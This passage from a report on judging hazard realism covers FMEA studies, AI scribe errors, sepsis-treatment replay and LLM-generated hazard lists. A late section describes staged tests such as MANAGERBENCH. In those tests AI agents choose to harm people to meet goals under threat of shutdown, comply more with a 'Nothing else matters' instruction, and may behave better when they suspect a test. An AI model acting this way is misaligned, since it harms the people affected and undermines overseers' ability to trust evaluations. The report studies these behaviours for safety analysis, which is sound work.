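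The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. Counting each partial match as half, the FMEA group found about 37% of the risks on the SWIFT list. If the 72 risks it found were also about 37% of all the risks that existed, there were roughly 190 in total. The two groups found about 110 different risks between them, so neither group would have found the other 80 or so.

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the two searches are independent, but both groups had the same facilitators and used the same diagram of the service. They would tend to miss the same things, so the true total is probably higher than 190.

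The diagram covered only the steps that the service controlled. Earlier incident investigations and observations of staff had identified communication with other healthcare services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although the service takes blood samples. Potts and colleagues compared the lists with these earlier findings only in general terms, so their study doesn't give the percentage of incidents missed.

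All ten participants said their workshop had identified realistic hazards. They may well have been right, but their approval was not evidence of how many hazards the workshop had missed.

### Why the scores and the reports disagree

Shebl and colleagues also compared how often the teams expected each failure with how often staff had reported it, and found little relationship. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the people who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. One failure that a team had scored as happening every three or four days appeared in the incident database as "rare".

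Low reporting, rather than exaggeration by the teams, could explain much of the difference. A failure that happens every four days happens about 91 times a year. If staff report 1% of these cases, the database will gain roughly one report a year.

The comparison was also small, with at most 13 incidents matching a failure on the teams' list, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. It gives analysts reason to distrust frequency scores, but it does not show that the incident database was more accurate.

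Severity ratings also differed. Every matched incident in the database had caused minor harm or none, while most of the teams' scores were between five and seven on a ten-point scale. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have been imagining the worst possible effect, whereas the people reporting incidents had seen what happened to the patient. Both ratings could be correct, because a failure that usually does little harm can occasionally do a great deal.

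### Hazards that never appear in the reports

Many hazards on these lists had no matching report. In the UK radiotherapy study, five failure modes accounted for 18 of the 25 incidents that the team had foreseen. The other seven incidents could match at most seven more failure modes, so at least 24 of the original 36 had no report.

The centre should not remove those 24 from its list. It treated 750 patients in the two years, so if every failure had been reported, the upper bound on the rate of a failure with no recorded events would be 3/750, or one patient in 250. A centre that treats about 350 such patients a year could still see a case every year.

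In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) began with 23 failure modes for radiotherapy at a German hospital. Over 15 months, staff reported no incidents of 12 of them. The researchers suggest that a failure may go unreported because it is too rare to have happened yet, because safeguards are preventing it, or because staff are not reporting it. Rarity was the likely explanation for eight of the 12, which experts had expected to occur no more than once a year. For the other four, the data could not show whether safeguards were working or reports were missing.

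A hazard may be absent from the record because it is unrealistic or because a safeguard prevents it, and confusing the two could be dangerous. Suppose a pharmacy check stops every penicillin prescription for a patient with a known allergy. The clinic sees no injuries, and a manager decides that the check is a waste of time. But the clinic had no injuries with the check in place, which is no evidence about what would happen without it. A hazard log entry such as "no reports in 10,000 notes, with pharmacy check in place" would make this harder to overlook than "never happens".

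### Using incidents to update the list

Kornek and colleagues linked their incident reporting system to the FMEA. Staff had a web page for their part of the treatment process, with a button for each failure mode on the FMEA's list. They could press the button that matched what had happened or create a new issue. If a relevant report matched no listed failure mode, a safety officer worked backward from it to the failures that might have contributed. A team from several professions reviewed each new failure mode before a button was added for it.

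Staff submitted 304 reports, of which 133 were relevant to the failure mode and effects analysis. Of these, 91 matched 11 of the 23 original failure modes. The team derived 16 new failure modes from the other 42 reports, which brought the total to 39. One of the new failure modes involved AI, in which a research model for outlining tumours on scans could mark normal tissue as a target for radiation.

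The added entries had risk scores about as high as those of the original entries, whereas the incidents that the UK team had failed to foresee were mostly minor. Kornek and colleagues suggest that the teams may have differed because they selected reports differently, since their own team did not derive new failure modes from reports with negligible effects.

The buttons may have influenced the results, because a problem already on the screen is easier to report. But when the list grew too long, some staff skipped it and chose "new issue" to save time. A clinic that copied this system for an AI scribe would need a short list of buttons and someone to sort misfiled reports.

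Kornek and colleagues also used the reports to test the experts' frequency ratings. After each report, they used a statistical test to compare the experts' rating with the next rate up on the scale. The test favoured the higher rate once the reports were about nine times as likely under that rate. For example, suppose the experts' rating is four events a year and the next rate up is 12. Four reports in six months would be only 1.5 times as likely under the higher rate, which is too little to raise the rating. Six reports would be about 13 times as likely, which is enough.

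Only one rating changed. Experts had expected missing or wrongly drawn outlines of vulnerable organs several times a year, but staff reported 68 cases in 15 months, or more than four a month. The team raised the rating to "once a month", and the hospital improved its procedures and training. The new rating still looks low, but the method allowed a rating to rise by only one step.

The team never lowered a rating, because a lack of reports might only mean that staff had stopped reporting. This helps the team avoid dismissing real hazards, but it also means ratings can only go up. To avoid this, Kornek and colleagues suggest having software count successes as well as failures. For example, a hospital database can show how often staff finished a task on time, whether or not anyone complained about delays.

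For an AI scribe, a program could search every transcript for a mention of an allergy and check whether the signed note contains it. The check would raise r without asking clinicians to do anything, but it would miss any allergy the scribe had failed to transcribe, so someone would still have to listen to a sample of recordings.

### What the record confirms about AI scribes

Researchers have confirmed several of the hazards feared from AI scribes, at least in draft notes. Biro and colleagues prepared scripts from 11 real outpatient visits and had people read them aloud to two commercial products. They found 127 errors, 88 of them omissions, in 31 of the 44 drafts. Kuhn describes another simulated test, of five products, in which an average of 26.3% of the key clinical details were missing or wrong.

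In the UC Davis pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe in working clinics for two months in 2024. They produced 7,545 notes and checked 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and real remarks that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. One draft listed an anxiety drug for the patient, but the patient's spouse was the one taking it. Another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan.

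The physicians rated 19 of the 356 drafts as containing an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. If those drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained such an error. They may not have been typical, because the physicians were volunteers and most checked fewer drafts than the researchers asked for. The ratings were also subjective. Falsely stating that a patient was taking methadone received a 3 out of 5, while failing to mention a CT scan received the maximum.

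The physicians may also have missed some omissions, because they usually checked a draft a few hours after the visit and had to remember what the patient had said. Biro and colleagues point out that this may make omissions the hardest errors to notice, whereas a wrong statement is visible in the draft. An audit that relies on the clinician's memory therefore has the same weakness as the safeguard it is supposed to test.

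This weakness matters even more in the Hawaiian pilot, where clinicians used a scribe for more than 25,600 notes and judged its safety by checking their own notes. They rated 494 notes, about 2% of the total, and gave 82.5% of them one of the top two marks for thoroughness. A clinician who has forgotten that the patient mentioned penicillin will not notice that the note omits it, so a high mark for thoroughness does not rule out omissions.

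The evidence on unfair treatment is limited. Physicians at UC Davis reported bias in only four drafts, but they were judging one note at a time. If a scribe leaves out more of what some groups of patients say, each note could look acceptable, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared notes across groups.

| Feared hazard or link | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Draft omits something important | Found in both simulated and real visits | Confirmed |
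| Draft contains invented content | 41 of 356 drafts at UC Davis | Confirmed |
| Draft gives a wrong drug, dose or instruction | Examples from UC Davis and from cardiologists | Confirmed, frequency unclear |
| Drafts are worse for some groups of patients | Speech recognition research, four reports of bias | Plausible, barely measured |
| Clinician signs a serious error | Unedited notes, which have other explanations | Likely, unmeasured |
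| Patient is injured as a result | None of these studies traced an injury | Open |

### Why evidence of harm is still missing

The 19 serious ratings at UC Davis describe what *could* happen if an error stayed in the note. The physicians had just found these errors, so they were in a good position to correct them. The count leaves out the errors that nobody found, which are more dangerous.

Reviews of the field describe the same gap. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (2025) calls the effect on clinical outcomes a major unexamined area, and *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* calls for more research on how omissions and wrong content affect health. Kuhn, who searched the literature up to May 2026, concludes that precise claims about the safety of particular products across different settings are not yet possible.

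Harm of this kind is hard to detect. It may happen months after the visit, in a different hospital. The doctor treating an allergic reaction there has no reason to suspect that a scribe wrote the earlier note, and she would probably report a prescribing error, if she reported anything. The clinic that used the scribe might never hear about it.

A hazard may also be too rare to show up in an ordinary pilot. If one note in 20,000 led to a serious injury, the UC Davis pilot would have had about a 31% chance of causing at least one. At the same rate, a health system with two million AI-drafted notes a year would expect 100 such injuries a year.

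Researchers could look for harm more directly by comparing signed notes with recordings, identifying patients whose allergies were left out of the notes, and tracking those patients' later prescriptions. They would also have to warn the patients and correct the notes, which would prevent some of the injuries they were trying to count. But they could still count how many patients had already received a drug that their allergies should have ruled out.

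To judge whether scribes make care more dangerous overall, researchers would also need to know how often clinicians omit allergies from notes they write themselves. Kuhn cites a blinded comparison of notes from 97 visits, in which the AI notes were more thorough than specialists' notes but also more likely to contain invented content. A clinic could therefore have fewer missing allergies with a scribe than without one. A missing allergy would still be a realistic hazard, because it can harm patients either way, but the comparison would affect how the clinic should respond.

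### How far unverified user reports count

Many accounts of AI scribe errors come from people whom nobody can interview. For *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026) collected 2,267 passages from discussions in four Reddit communities aimed at clinicians. Contributors described omissions, invented content and remarks attributed to the wrong person, as well as crashes and trouble with copying and pasting.

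The researchers treat these accounts as reported experiences and say that their study design cannot confirm harm to patients. They did not verify that the contributors were physicians. The numbers also can't show how common the problems are, because many searches paired a product's name with words such as "error", "wrong" or "hallucination". Users whose scribe worked well were much less likely to appear in the results.

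Such reports can still help establish that an error is possible. Suppose five people independently describe the same error, and each account has an even chance of being accurate. The probability that at least one is accurate is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. But if four are repeating a story that the fifth told, the probability is only 50%. Analysts should therefore look for signs that the accounts are independent, such as different products, dates or clinical details, before giving weight to the number of reports.

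Testing a report is often easier than deciding whether to believe it. The cardiologists who caught the chemotherapy line also saw their scribe turn the heart drug nebivolol into a Dutch phrase meaning "patient reports no fun". If an anonymous user had posted that story, a clinic with the same product could have checked it by saying the drug's name 20 times and reading the drafts. If the error appeared, the poster's identity would no longer matter. If it didn't, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 15% on the error rate under those conditions, which would rule out a frequent error but not an occasional one.

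A claim that a patient was injured is much harder to test, because the clinic would need the note, the recording and the patient's later records. Until someone obtains these, an analyst can write "reported, unverified" in the hazard log and use the report as a reason to audit similar notes. The analyst should not count the report as a confirmed injury, or dismiss the hazard just because the only person who reported it was anonymous.

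## Judging hazards that have no precedent

Incident reports, logs and complaints describe what has already happened. If analysts accept a hazard as realistic only when it resembles a past event, they will reject every new hazard, including those that a change to the system has just created.

Suppose the vendor of an AI scribe launched a feature this morning that turns each signed note into draft prescriptions. A patient mentions that her husband takes a blood thinner, the scribe lists the drug as hers, and the feature drafts a prescription for it. Nobody has reported this kind of error yet because the feature is so new.

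Part of this chain of events has a precedent, since a draft in the UC Davis pilot listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's. There is no precedent for the feature copying such an error into a prescription, or for the clinician then approving it. Many hazards that look unprecedented are probably similar, with familiar steps in a new order, so analysts should look for a precedent for each step and focus on the steps that have none.

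### Four substitutes for a record

For those links, analysts can get evidence in four other ways:

| Substitute | How a clinic could use it for the prescription feature | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: run the system on past cases | Feed last year's notes to the feature and count the wrong drugs | Whether clinicians would approve the drafts, and what would happen next |
| Simulation: replace part of the world with a model | Generate thousands of artificial visits in which patients mention relatives' drugs | Anything the builders of the simulation left out or got wrong |
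| Staged trial: put real users in an arranged situation | Plant a wrong prescription and see which clinicians notice | How the same people behave when they are tired and nobody is watching |
| Analogy: use evidence from another system | Ask a hospital with a similar feature what has gone wrong | Every difference between the two systems |

Replay and simulation can easily cover thousands of cases, but staged trials are usually small. If 30 clinicians all catch the planted prescription, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10% by the 3/n rule.

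Analogy is the easiest of the four to misuse, because two systems with the same name can differ in most other ways. Most of the evidence on the NarxCare risk score was analogy, because it came from models that researchers had rebuilt. An analyst who relies on an analogy should write down the differences that affect the chain. For the prescription feature, the analyst would note, for example, whether the other hospital's software checks each new drug against the patient's existing medication list.

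### Replaying past cases: the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used replay to study the AI Clinician, which nobody had yet used on patients. The system recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but often find it hard to judge the dose and timing. The software learned from hospital records by *reinforcement learning*, which looks for the decisions that lead to the most reward. It received a positive reward if a patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and a negative one if the patient had died.

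Experts do not agree on the best treatment for sepsis, and no simulator was good enough to explore dangerous doses safely. Festor and colleagues therefore looked for decisions that were obviously dangerous. Expert clinicians worked over several rounds, using the medical literature, to define situations in which a patient gets too little or too much of either treatment. They arrived at four. The researchers then counted how often each one arose among 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records:

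| | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Decision points with this condition | Doctors made the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low blood pressure | No vasopressors and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| B | High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressors | 118,869 | 3% |
| C | Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| D | Normal blood pressure, but signs of too much fluid already | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

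The study calls these four entries hazards. In STPA, each is an unsafe control action, and the hazard is the state that follows, such as a patient's low blood pressure going untreated.

Doctors made at least one of the four decisions at 21,489 points, and the AI Clinician recommended at least one at 20,079. Because medicine has no clear cut-off for low or high blood pressure, the researchers repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds. The AI Clinician did better than the doctors in situations A, B and D, but the difference in C was not statistically significant. The researchers' test treats each decision as independent, but a single patient contributes many decisions, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the test results indicate.

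The researchers then retrained the software with a new reward that subtracted 30 points, a figure they found by trial and error, whenever a decision in the records met one of the four definitions. The new version recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors made. It also suggested low doses of vasopressors more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that doctors had left untreated.

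The improvement is modest, given that the researchers had penalised exactly these decisions. They also seem to have measured it on the records they used for training. The result shows that the software partly learned the four rules, but it is little evidence of how the software would handle a hazard those rules don't cover. Festor and colleagues name several other hazards that a finished system would have to avoid, including giving rapid infusions of fluid to patients with heart failure.

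A simple filter could block all 18,929 recommendations, but some of them may have been right. When doctors choose the "hazardous" option more than half the time, as they did in A and C, the definition probably includes some sound decisions. The researchers found that the patients involved in A tended to be less ill, so doctors may have chosen to tolerate a low reading. Some were probably dying patients whom the researchers had tried to exclude. In B, doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose after some brain haemorrhages. The records do not give the doctors' reasons, so replay cannot separate these cases from mistakes.

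### What replay cannot show at the bedside

Replay tests each recommendation on a patient whom someone else treated. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low at noon. The doctor gives nothing, and by four o'clock it has fallen further. The AI Clinician would have recommended a vasopressor at noon. The four o'clock entry describes an untreated patient, so it cannot show how the patient would have responded to the drug or what the software would have recommended next. Following a series of recommendations could put a patient in a condition that rarely appears in the records, so the software would have had little data on it to learn from.

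Judging one decision-maker from another's records is difficult, so Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions. They did estimate an overall value for each way of treating patients, with 99.5 for the original software, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for the doctors. These estimates come from the same records and depend on how the researchers defined the reward. Part of the drop from 99.5 to 90 comes simply from adding penalties to the score.

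Replay also leaves out the doctor who receives the advice. She might reject a dangerous dose, accept it because she is busy, or ignore good advice because the software was wrong earlier. The researchers say the system needs further work in its clinical setting, and they did no field testing. An analyst could therefore record that the software recommends hazardous doses for real patients' data, but not whether a doctor would give them. A staged trial could test this by showing doctors realistic cases that include a few dangerous recommendations.

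Analysts can replay only the hazards that the data can describe. In C, the researchers used pressure in the central veins to judge whether a patient lacked fluid, which they call a poor proxy but the closest one in the data.

### When a language model writes the list

Experts needed several rounds of work to identify the four hazards for the AI Clinician. A language model can suggest 100 in a few minutes, including some that no analyst would have thought of, but someone still has to work out which of them could happen.

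In an early experiment, Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, described three versions of a water heater to ChatGPT in short sentences. They then asked it 78 questions based on STPA, such as whether the controller could overheat the water by switching on the heater too early, and classified every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

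Researchers found something useful in 64% of ChatGPT's answers and something incorrect in 59%. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest water heater to 36% for the most complex. In one answer, ChatGPT claimed that the tank's inlet valve had no effect on the temperature of the water flowing out, although letting cold water into the tank lowers that temperature.

These figures are for a model from January 2023 and don't show what current models can do. Diemert and Weber also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to use "no" and "unlikely" interchangeably, so an analyst could not tell whether an answer meant that a hazard was impossible or only rare. Anyone who uses a newer model to screen hazards can test for this problem by including both rare hazards and physically impossible ones.

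The researchers could mark the answers because they understood water heaters. Nobody has a complete list of correct answers for a complex system, so researchers need another way to judge whether hazards are realistic.

### Measuring realism by likeness to past accidents

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) used past incidents to judge realism. Its tool, HaGen, generates aviation scenarios in the style of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA collection of voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The user names an outcome, such as an emergency landing, and a language model lists contributing factors and writes a short story that connects them.

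The researchers took 9,964 reports and set aside 1,993 for testing. They tried 12 versions of HaGen, using three small language models and two kinds of prompt, with or without extra training on the reports. Each version wrote 200 scenarios. The researchers first checked whether a scenario had the right format, used permitted categories and led to the requested outcome. They then measured its realism by finding the most similar report in the test set.

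For the factors, they used the *Jaccard distance*, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common:

d = 1 − (factors in both) / (factors in either)

Suppose a scenario contains icing, night, climb and navigation failure, while the closest report contains icing, night, climb and a communication breakdown. They share three of the five distinct factors across both, so d = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

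The version the researchers chose as best overall had an average distance of 0.54, and 13% of its scenarios failed the first check. Another version scored better on realism, at 0.44, but only five of its 200 scenarios were valid. HaGen did about as well as six older methods that generate only lists of factors. Statistical tests could distinguish these methods only from random selection, not from one another.

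Under this measure, a scenario copied from a real report would look perfectly realistic, while a new kind of accident would look unrealistic however likely it was. Mascia and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, calling the measure conservative because an event can be plausible without resembling any earlier one. They suggest that expert ratings could capture such cases, but they did not collect any.

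Their second version, HaGen+, treats novelty somewhat better. A separate search algorithm picks the factors, and the language model writes only the story. The algorithm requires each scenario to differ at least slightly from past events, and it scores plausibility by asking which *parts* of the scenario have a precedent. For a scenario with p causes, the score is:

π = δ₁/C(p,1) + δ₂/C(p,2) + … + δₚ/C(p,p)

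Here δₖ is the number of combinations of k causes that have occurred at least once with the outcome, and C(p,k) is the number of such combinations that are possible. Take a scenario with three causes. If every cause and every pair has a precedent but all three have never occurred together, the score is 3/3 + 3/3 + 0/1 = 2, out of a maximum of 3. If one of the causes has no precedent at all, the score is at most 2/3 + 1/3 + 0/1 = 1. (The paper also prints a second version of the formula as if it were equivalent, but that version gives different values.)

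Scenarios that combine familiar causes in new ways can therefore still score well, but scenarios with new causes score lower. This matches the researchers' definition of "novel" as a plausible combination that nobody has listed before. The score would work well for the scribe's prescription feature if the database already held reports of misattributed drugs, but it would work badly for the first accident caused by a new kind of cockpit software. HaGen's list of permitted categories might not include that software, and a scenario that used an unlisted category would fail the first check.

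The reports also under-represent catastrophic accidents, because only survivors file them. Scenarios that resemble such accidents will therefore tend to score as less realistic than they should.

Researchers could test HaGen more convincingly by giving it only reports from before a cutoff date, such as 2020, and counting how many of its scenarios occurred afterwards. Each scenario that occurred would be a new hazard that the tool had predicted, though scenarios that have not happened yet might still be realistic.

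### Checking the form of an analysis

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models for STPA and then checks the result. A model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank entry for every control action under each of STPA's four headings. The model must fill each entry with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies, so it cannot accidentally omit a case.

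The tool then runs eight automatic checks for problems such as vague wording, overconfident claims, unverified safety standards and missing links between hazards and constraints. If any errors remain, it does not produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer gives a written reason for overriding the block.

To test the tool's instructions, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing citations, and graded the answers from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 without special instructions and 1.85 with 21 rules written for hazard analysis. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

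These checks and grades do not measure whether a hazard could happen, so an impossible hazard can pass every check if it is clearly worded and linked to a loss. Judgements about realism appear mostly in the explanations of why a case does not apply, and the checks do not test whether those explanations are true. In one set of runs, eight of a model's replies were cut off, and the tool recorded them as "N/A". An auditor can trace these entries, but a hurried reader could mistake them for decisions that no hazard exists.

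The researchers acknowledge that no practising safety engineers have independently scored the tool's analyses. Without such scores, the differences between models are also hard to interpret. Across three conventional systems, one model averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system and another averaged 183. The longer lists may contain hazards that are absent from the shorter ones, or more duplicates and impossible cases. An engineer who spent five minutes on each entry would need almost four hours to review 45 entries and about 15 hours to review 183.

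### Whether a machine's draft narrows the search

An engineer who spends 15 hours checking an AI-generated list of hazards may have little time left to look for hazards missing from it. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that this can make the final analysis worse than one written without AI. The "shadow" is the set of hazards a reviewer fails to consider because the AI's draft has narrowed her thinking.

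Siddique describes four causes and assigns each an illustrative value:

| Cause | Share of the reviewer's ability that remains |
|---|---|
| The draft's categories limit what she thinks of | 80% |
| She spends most of her time checking the draft | 30% |
| She doubts and drops some hazards that the draft lacks | 70% |
| Managers shorten the schedule because the draft was quick | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 10%. Suppose she would find 85% of all hazards by herself, while the AI finds 65%. With the draft in front of her, she finds only about 8.6% of the hazards that the AI missed (10% of 85%). The combined result is:

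0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

The engineer and the AI together find 68% of the hazards, compared with 85% for the engineer alone. If the draft had no effect on her thinking or her schedule, they would find about 95%.

The calculation follows from the assumptions, but Siddique says that nobody has measured the assumed values in safety engineering. Some of them could be far too pessimistic. The second assumption is that an engineer with 30% of the time finds 30% of the hazards, but people probably find the easiest ones first. The paper gives 74% as the share of hazards that an AI must find for its draft to do no harm, but the paper's formula gives about 84%.

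By the same formula, if the AI finds 65% of the hazards, its draft does no harm as long as the reviewer keeps at least 67% of her ability to find the hazards the draft misses. The disagreement is over whether real reviewers keep that much, so a study would need to measure how much they keep.

The evidence is indirect and mixed. Siddique cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities, but the consultants were not looking for hazards. The mechanics who underestimated the missing branches of a fault tree are a closer comparison, although they only estimated frequencies and did not have to find new causes. But Diemert and Weber report that reading ChatGPT's explanations, including wrong ones, prompted them to think critically and often led to further insights. They were two experienced analysts running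 their own experiment, so a tired engineer with a deadline might react differently.

A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether an AI draft makes engineers overlook hazards it omits. Researchers could ask two groups of engineers to analyse the same system, give only one group the draft, and compare how many hazards each group finds that the draft lacks. Until someone does this, teams can avoid much of the risk by having engineers write their own list first and then asking the AI what they missed. This takes some time, but it is worthwhile even if the effect turns out to be small, because a second list made separately is more likely to contain something new.

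### Staged tests that critics call contrived

AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or running code, pose many hazards with few or no past incidents. Researchers often study these hazards by giving a language model a fictional job, a goal, and a chance to reach the goal by harming someone. A common objection is that these scenarios are too artificial to show what an agent would do in real use.

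*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that good assessments must put agents in realistic scenarios. It rates recent staged tests well above questionnaires, but objects that they have not yet been shown to measure what they are supposed to measure, a property called *construct validity*. An agent that leaks a file in one invented office might have a general tendency to put goals above rules, or it might be responding to cues in that particular story. *The Shadow Self* (2026) makes the narrower criticism that earlier tests relied on a few hand-crafted scenarios.

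*AM-Bench* (2026) tries to address such objections with 35 scenarios, one for each combination of five threats and seven industries that already use AI heavily, including healthcare and finance. Choosing these industries makes the settings more realistic, but an industry can use AI every day without its agents ever facing the situation in the test. The scenarios leave out additional outside pressures so that researchers can attribute any misconduct to the threat itself. With only one scenario per combination, however, researchers cannot easily separate the effect of the industry from that of the wording.

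*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,440 scenarios in which an AI manager chooses between a harmful option that meets its goal and a safe option that performs worse. In one group of scenarios the harm falls on people, and in a comparison group it falls only on objects such as furniture. Twenty-five people rated realism on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.0 for scenarios with harm to people and 3.4 for the comparison group.

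These ratings are limited evidence that the hazards are realistic. Each person in the main study rated the realism of one scenario, so the averages rest on about 40 ratings at most, even including a small preliminary study. The participants included psychotherapists, social workers, doctoral students and chief executives, and few of them are likely to have run a farm or an insurance office like those in the scenarios. They were also instructed to judge only the overall setting and to ignore the two options. A rating of 4 therefore means that someone found the setting believable, not that an AI manager would face that choice or that a company would let it decide alone.

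Details that make a scenario more convincing can also make it less likely. Simhi and colleagues added several pressures to make the conflict more realistic: the harm is small and hard to trace, the AI risks termination if it misses its goals, and competitors already use the harmful method. Each condition may be common by itself, but fewer deployments are likely to meet all three.

A contrived test can still show that a hazard is possible. If a model chooses to injure farm workers in a story, it can make that choice under those conditions. The objection is that the conditions may not occur in practice, which a company can often check. For example, the researchers added the instruction "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters" to the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, chose the harmless option in 56% of cases without the instruction and in fewer than 1%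 with it. A company that uses AI agents can search its own instructions for similar language.

Researchers could also remove the artificial features one at a time and see whether the behaviour persists. Simhi and colleagues skipped this step because of the cost. Some answers suggested that the models had recognised they were being tested. The hazard would look too rare if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, and too common if it treats the story as fiction and plays along.

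The test also allowed only two options and counted a refusal to choose as a failure. A deployed agent might be able to propose a third option or ask a manager. A hazard log should therefore record the conditions as well as the result, such as "chose the harmful option in a staged test, under threat of shutdown, with nobody to consult". If the company's own agents can consult someone, the analysts still need to find out whether they do.

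## Deciding which hazards to mitigate

A team that judges a hazard realistic still has to decide what to do about it. Staff at a clinic may agree that their AI scribe can omit an allergy but disagree about whether to add a confirmation screen, audit more notes or wait for the vendor's next release. If nobody decides, the hazard stays in the log without a safeguard, which is much the same result as rejecting it, but without anyone having to give a reason.

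### Four outcomes for an entry in the hazard log

To prevent this, a team can require every entry to end in one of four decisions:

| Outcome | When it fits | What the log must also record |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigate now | The hazard can occur here, and an affordable measure would reduce it | The measure, its owner, a deadline and a test of whether it works |
| Monitor | The hazard can occur, but no further measure seems worth its cost | What someone will count, how often, and the result that triggers action |
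| Investigate | Nobody knows whether a link in the chain occurs, and the answer could change the decision | The question, the method, a deadline and any temporary limit on use |
| Reject | Evidence rules out every known chain to the hazard in this deployment | The reason and a named event that reopens the entry |

"Monitor" is the easiest outcome to misuse. If a clinic chose it for allergies missing from notes and then just waited for reports, it would learn almost nothing, because people can't report omissions they haven't noticed. Someone would have to compare a sample of recordings with the signed notes every few months.

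Patients may need protection while analysts investigate a hazard. If nobody knows how well the scribe handles visits with an interpreter, the clinic can keep it out of those visits until someone has tested it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems with machine learning, recommend similar caution when analysts can't quantify how likely a machine-learning failure is. They suggest assuming the worst case if necessary and gaining experience through a limited deployment. If nobody can find a workable safeguard, the remaining options include redesigning the system, restricting its use and not deploying it.

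A clinic could reasonably reject the hazard "the scribe sends a wrong prescription to a pharmacy" if its AI scribe has no connection to the prescribing software. The clinic would record that reason in the hazard log and reopen the entry when anyone connects the two. A yearly review is a weaker safeguard, because the vendor could add the connection long before the next review. The person who approves software changes also has to know about the entry, so the clinic could add a question to its change-request form about whether the change reopens a rejected hazard.

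Bloomfield and colleagues let analysts leave out very unusual causes if they justify doing so. They also recommend reviewing the hazard analysis before a system enters a new environment, which would be a sensible time to reconsider nearly any rejected hazard.

The log template that Khlaaf proposes for AI systems has no column for the reason a hazard was rejected or for an event that would reopen it. Its columns cover a hazard's source, trigger and effects, a risk index, recommended mitigations, and the index after mitigation. Her sample entry concerns a skin cancer classifier that may miss cancers on skin tones under-represented in its training data. She rates this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable, but leaves the mitigation columns blank.

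### A sample entry

This entry is for an imaginary clinic that produces 20,000 AI-drafted notes a year:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | H-07, 12 March |
| Hazard | The signed record lacks an allergy that the patient reported |
| Loss | A drug injures a patient who had reported an allergy to it |
| Chain | The patient mentions an allergy; the draft omits it; the clinician signs; a later doctor relies on the record and prescribes the drug |
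| Can it occur here? | Yes |
| Evidence | An auditor compared 300 recordings with the signed notes. Twelve patients mentioned a new allergy, and one note omitted it |
| Not known | How often later doctors prescribe from the record without asking the patient |
| Existing safeguards | Clinicians read drafts before signing. The pharmacy checks prescriptions against the same record, so it would miss the same allergy |
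| Dissent | One doctor considers a single case too little evidence for another screen |
| Outcome | Mitigate now |
| Measure | The software refuses a signature until the clinician has confirmed the patient's allergies |
| Owner and deadline | Head of clinical software, 30 April |
| Test of the measure | By October, audit 300 visits in which patients mentioned a new allergy, and check how many clinicians confirmed within one second |
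| Reopen if | The vendor changes the model, the clinic starts using the scribe with interpreters, or anyone finds another omission after the screen is in use |

The October audit covers only visits with a new allergy because a repeat of the first audit would include only about 12 relevant patients, and the clinic could easily find no omissions among them even if the screen did nothing. Among 300 relevant patients, it would expect about 25 omissions if the original rate of one in 12 were correct and had not changed.

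The team also times the confirmations because a safeguard can introduce new failures, which Bloomfield and colleagues recommend checking for in every control. Clinicians might click through the screen without thinking, or read the draft less carefully because they expect the screen to catch mistakes. Khlaaf advises teams to recalculate the risk index after each set of mitigations and repeat the process until no undesirable risk remains. The clinic should wait for the October results before lowering its rating, since installing the screen doesn't prove that it works.

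### The risk priority number

Teams that use FMEA often multiply its three scores, each usually from 1 to 10, to get a *risk priority number*, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means that the failure is hard to detect. Suppose a team scores "the scribe records the wrong follow-up date" 4 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which gives an RPN of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If one member then argues that this practically never happens at their clinic and the team lowers occurrence to 1, the RPN falls to 4 × 1 × 4 = 16. This single judgement about realism cuts the score by three-quarters, and if the team acts only on failures above 50, it also takes the failure off the work list.

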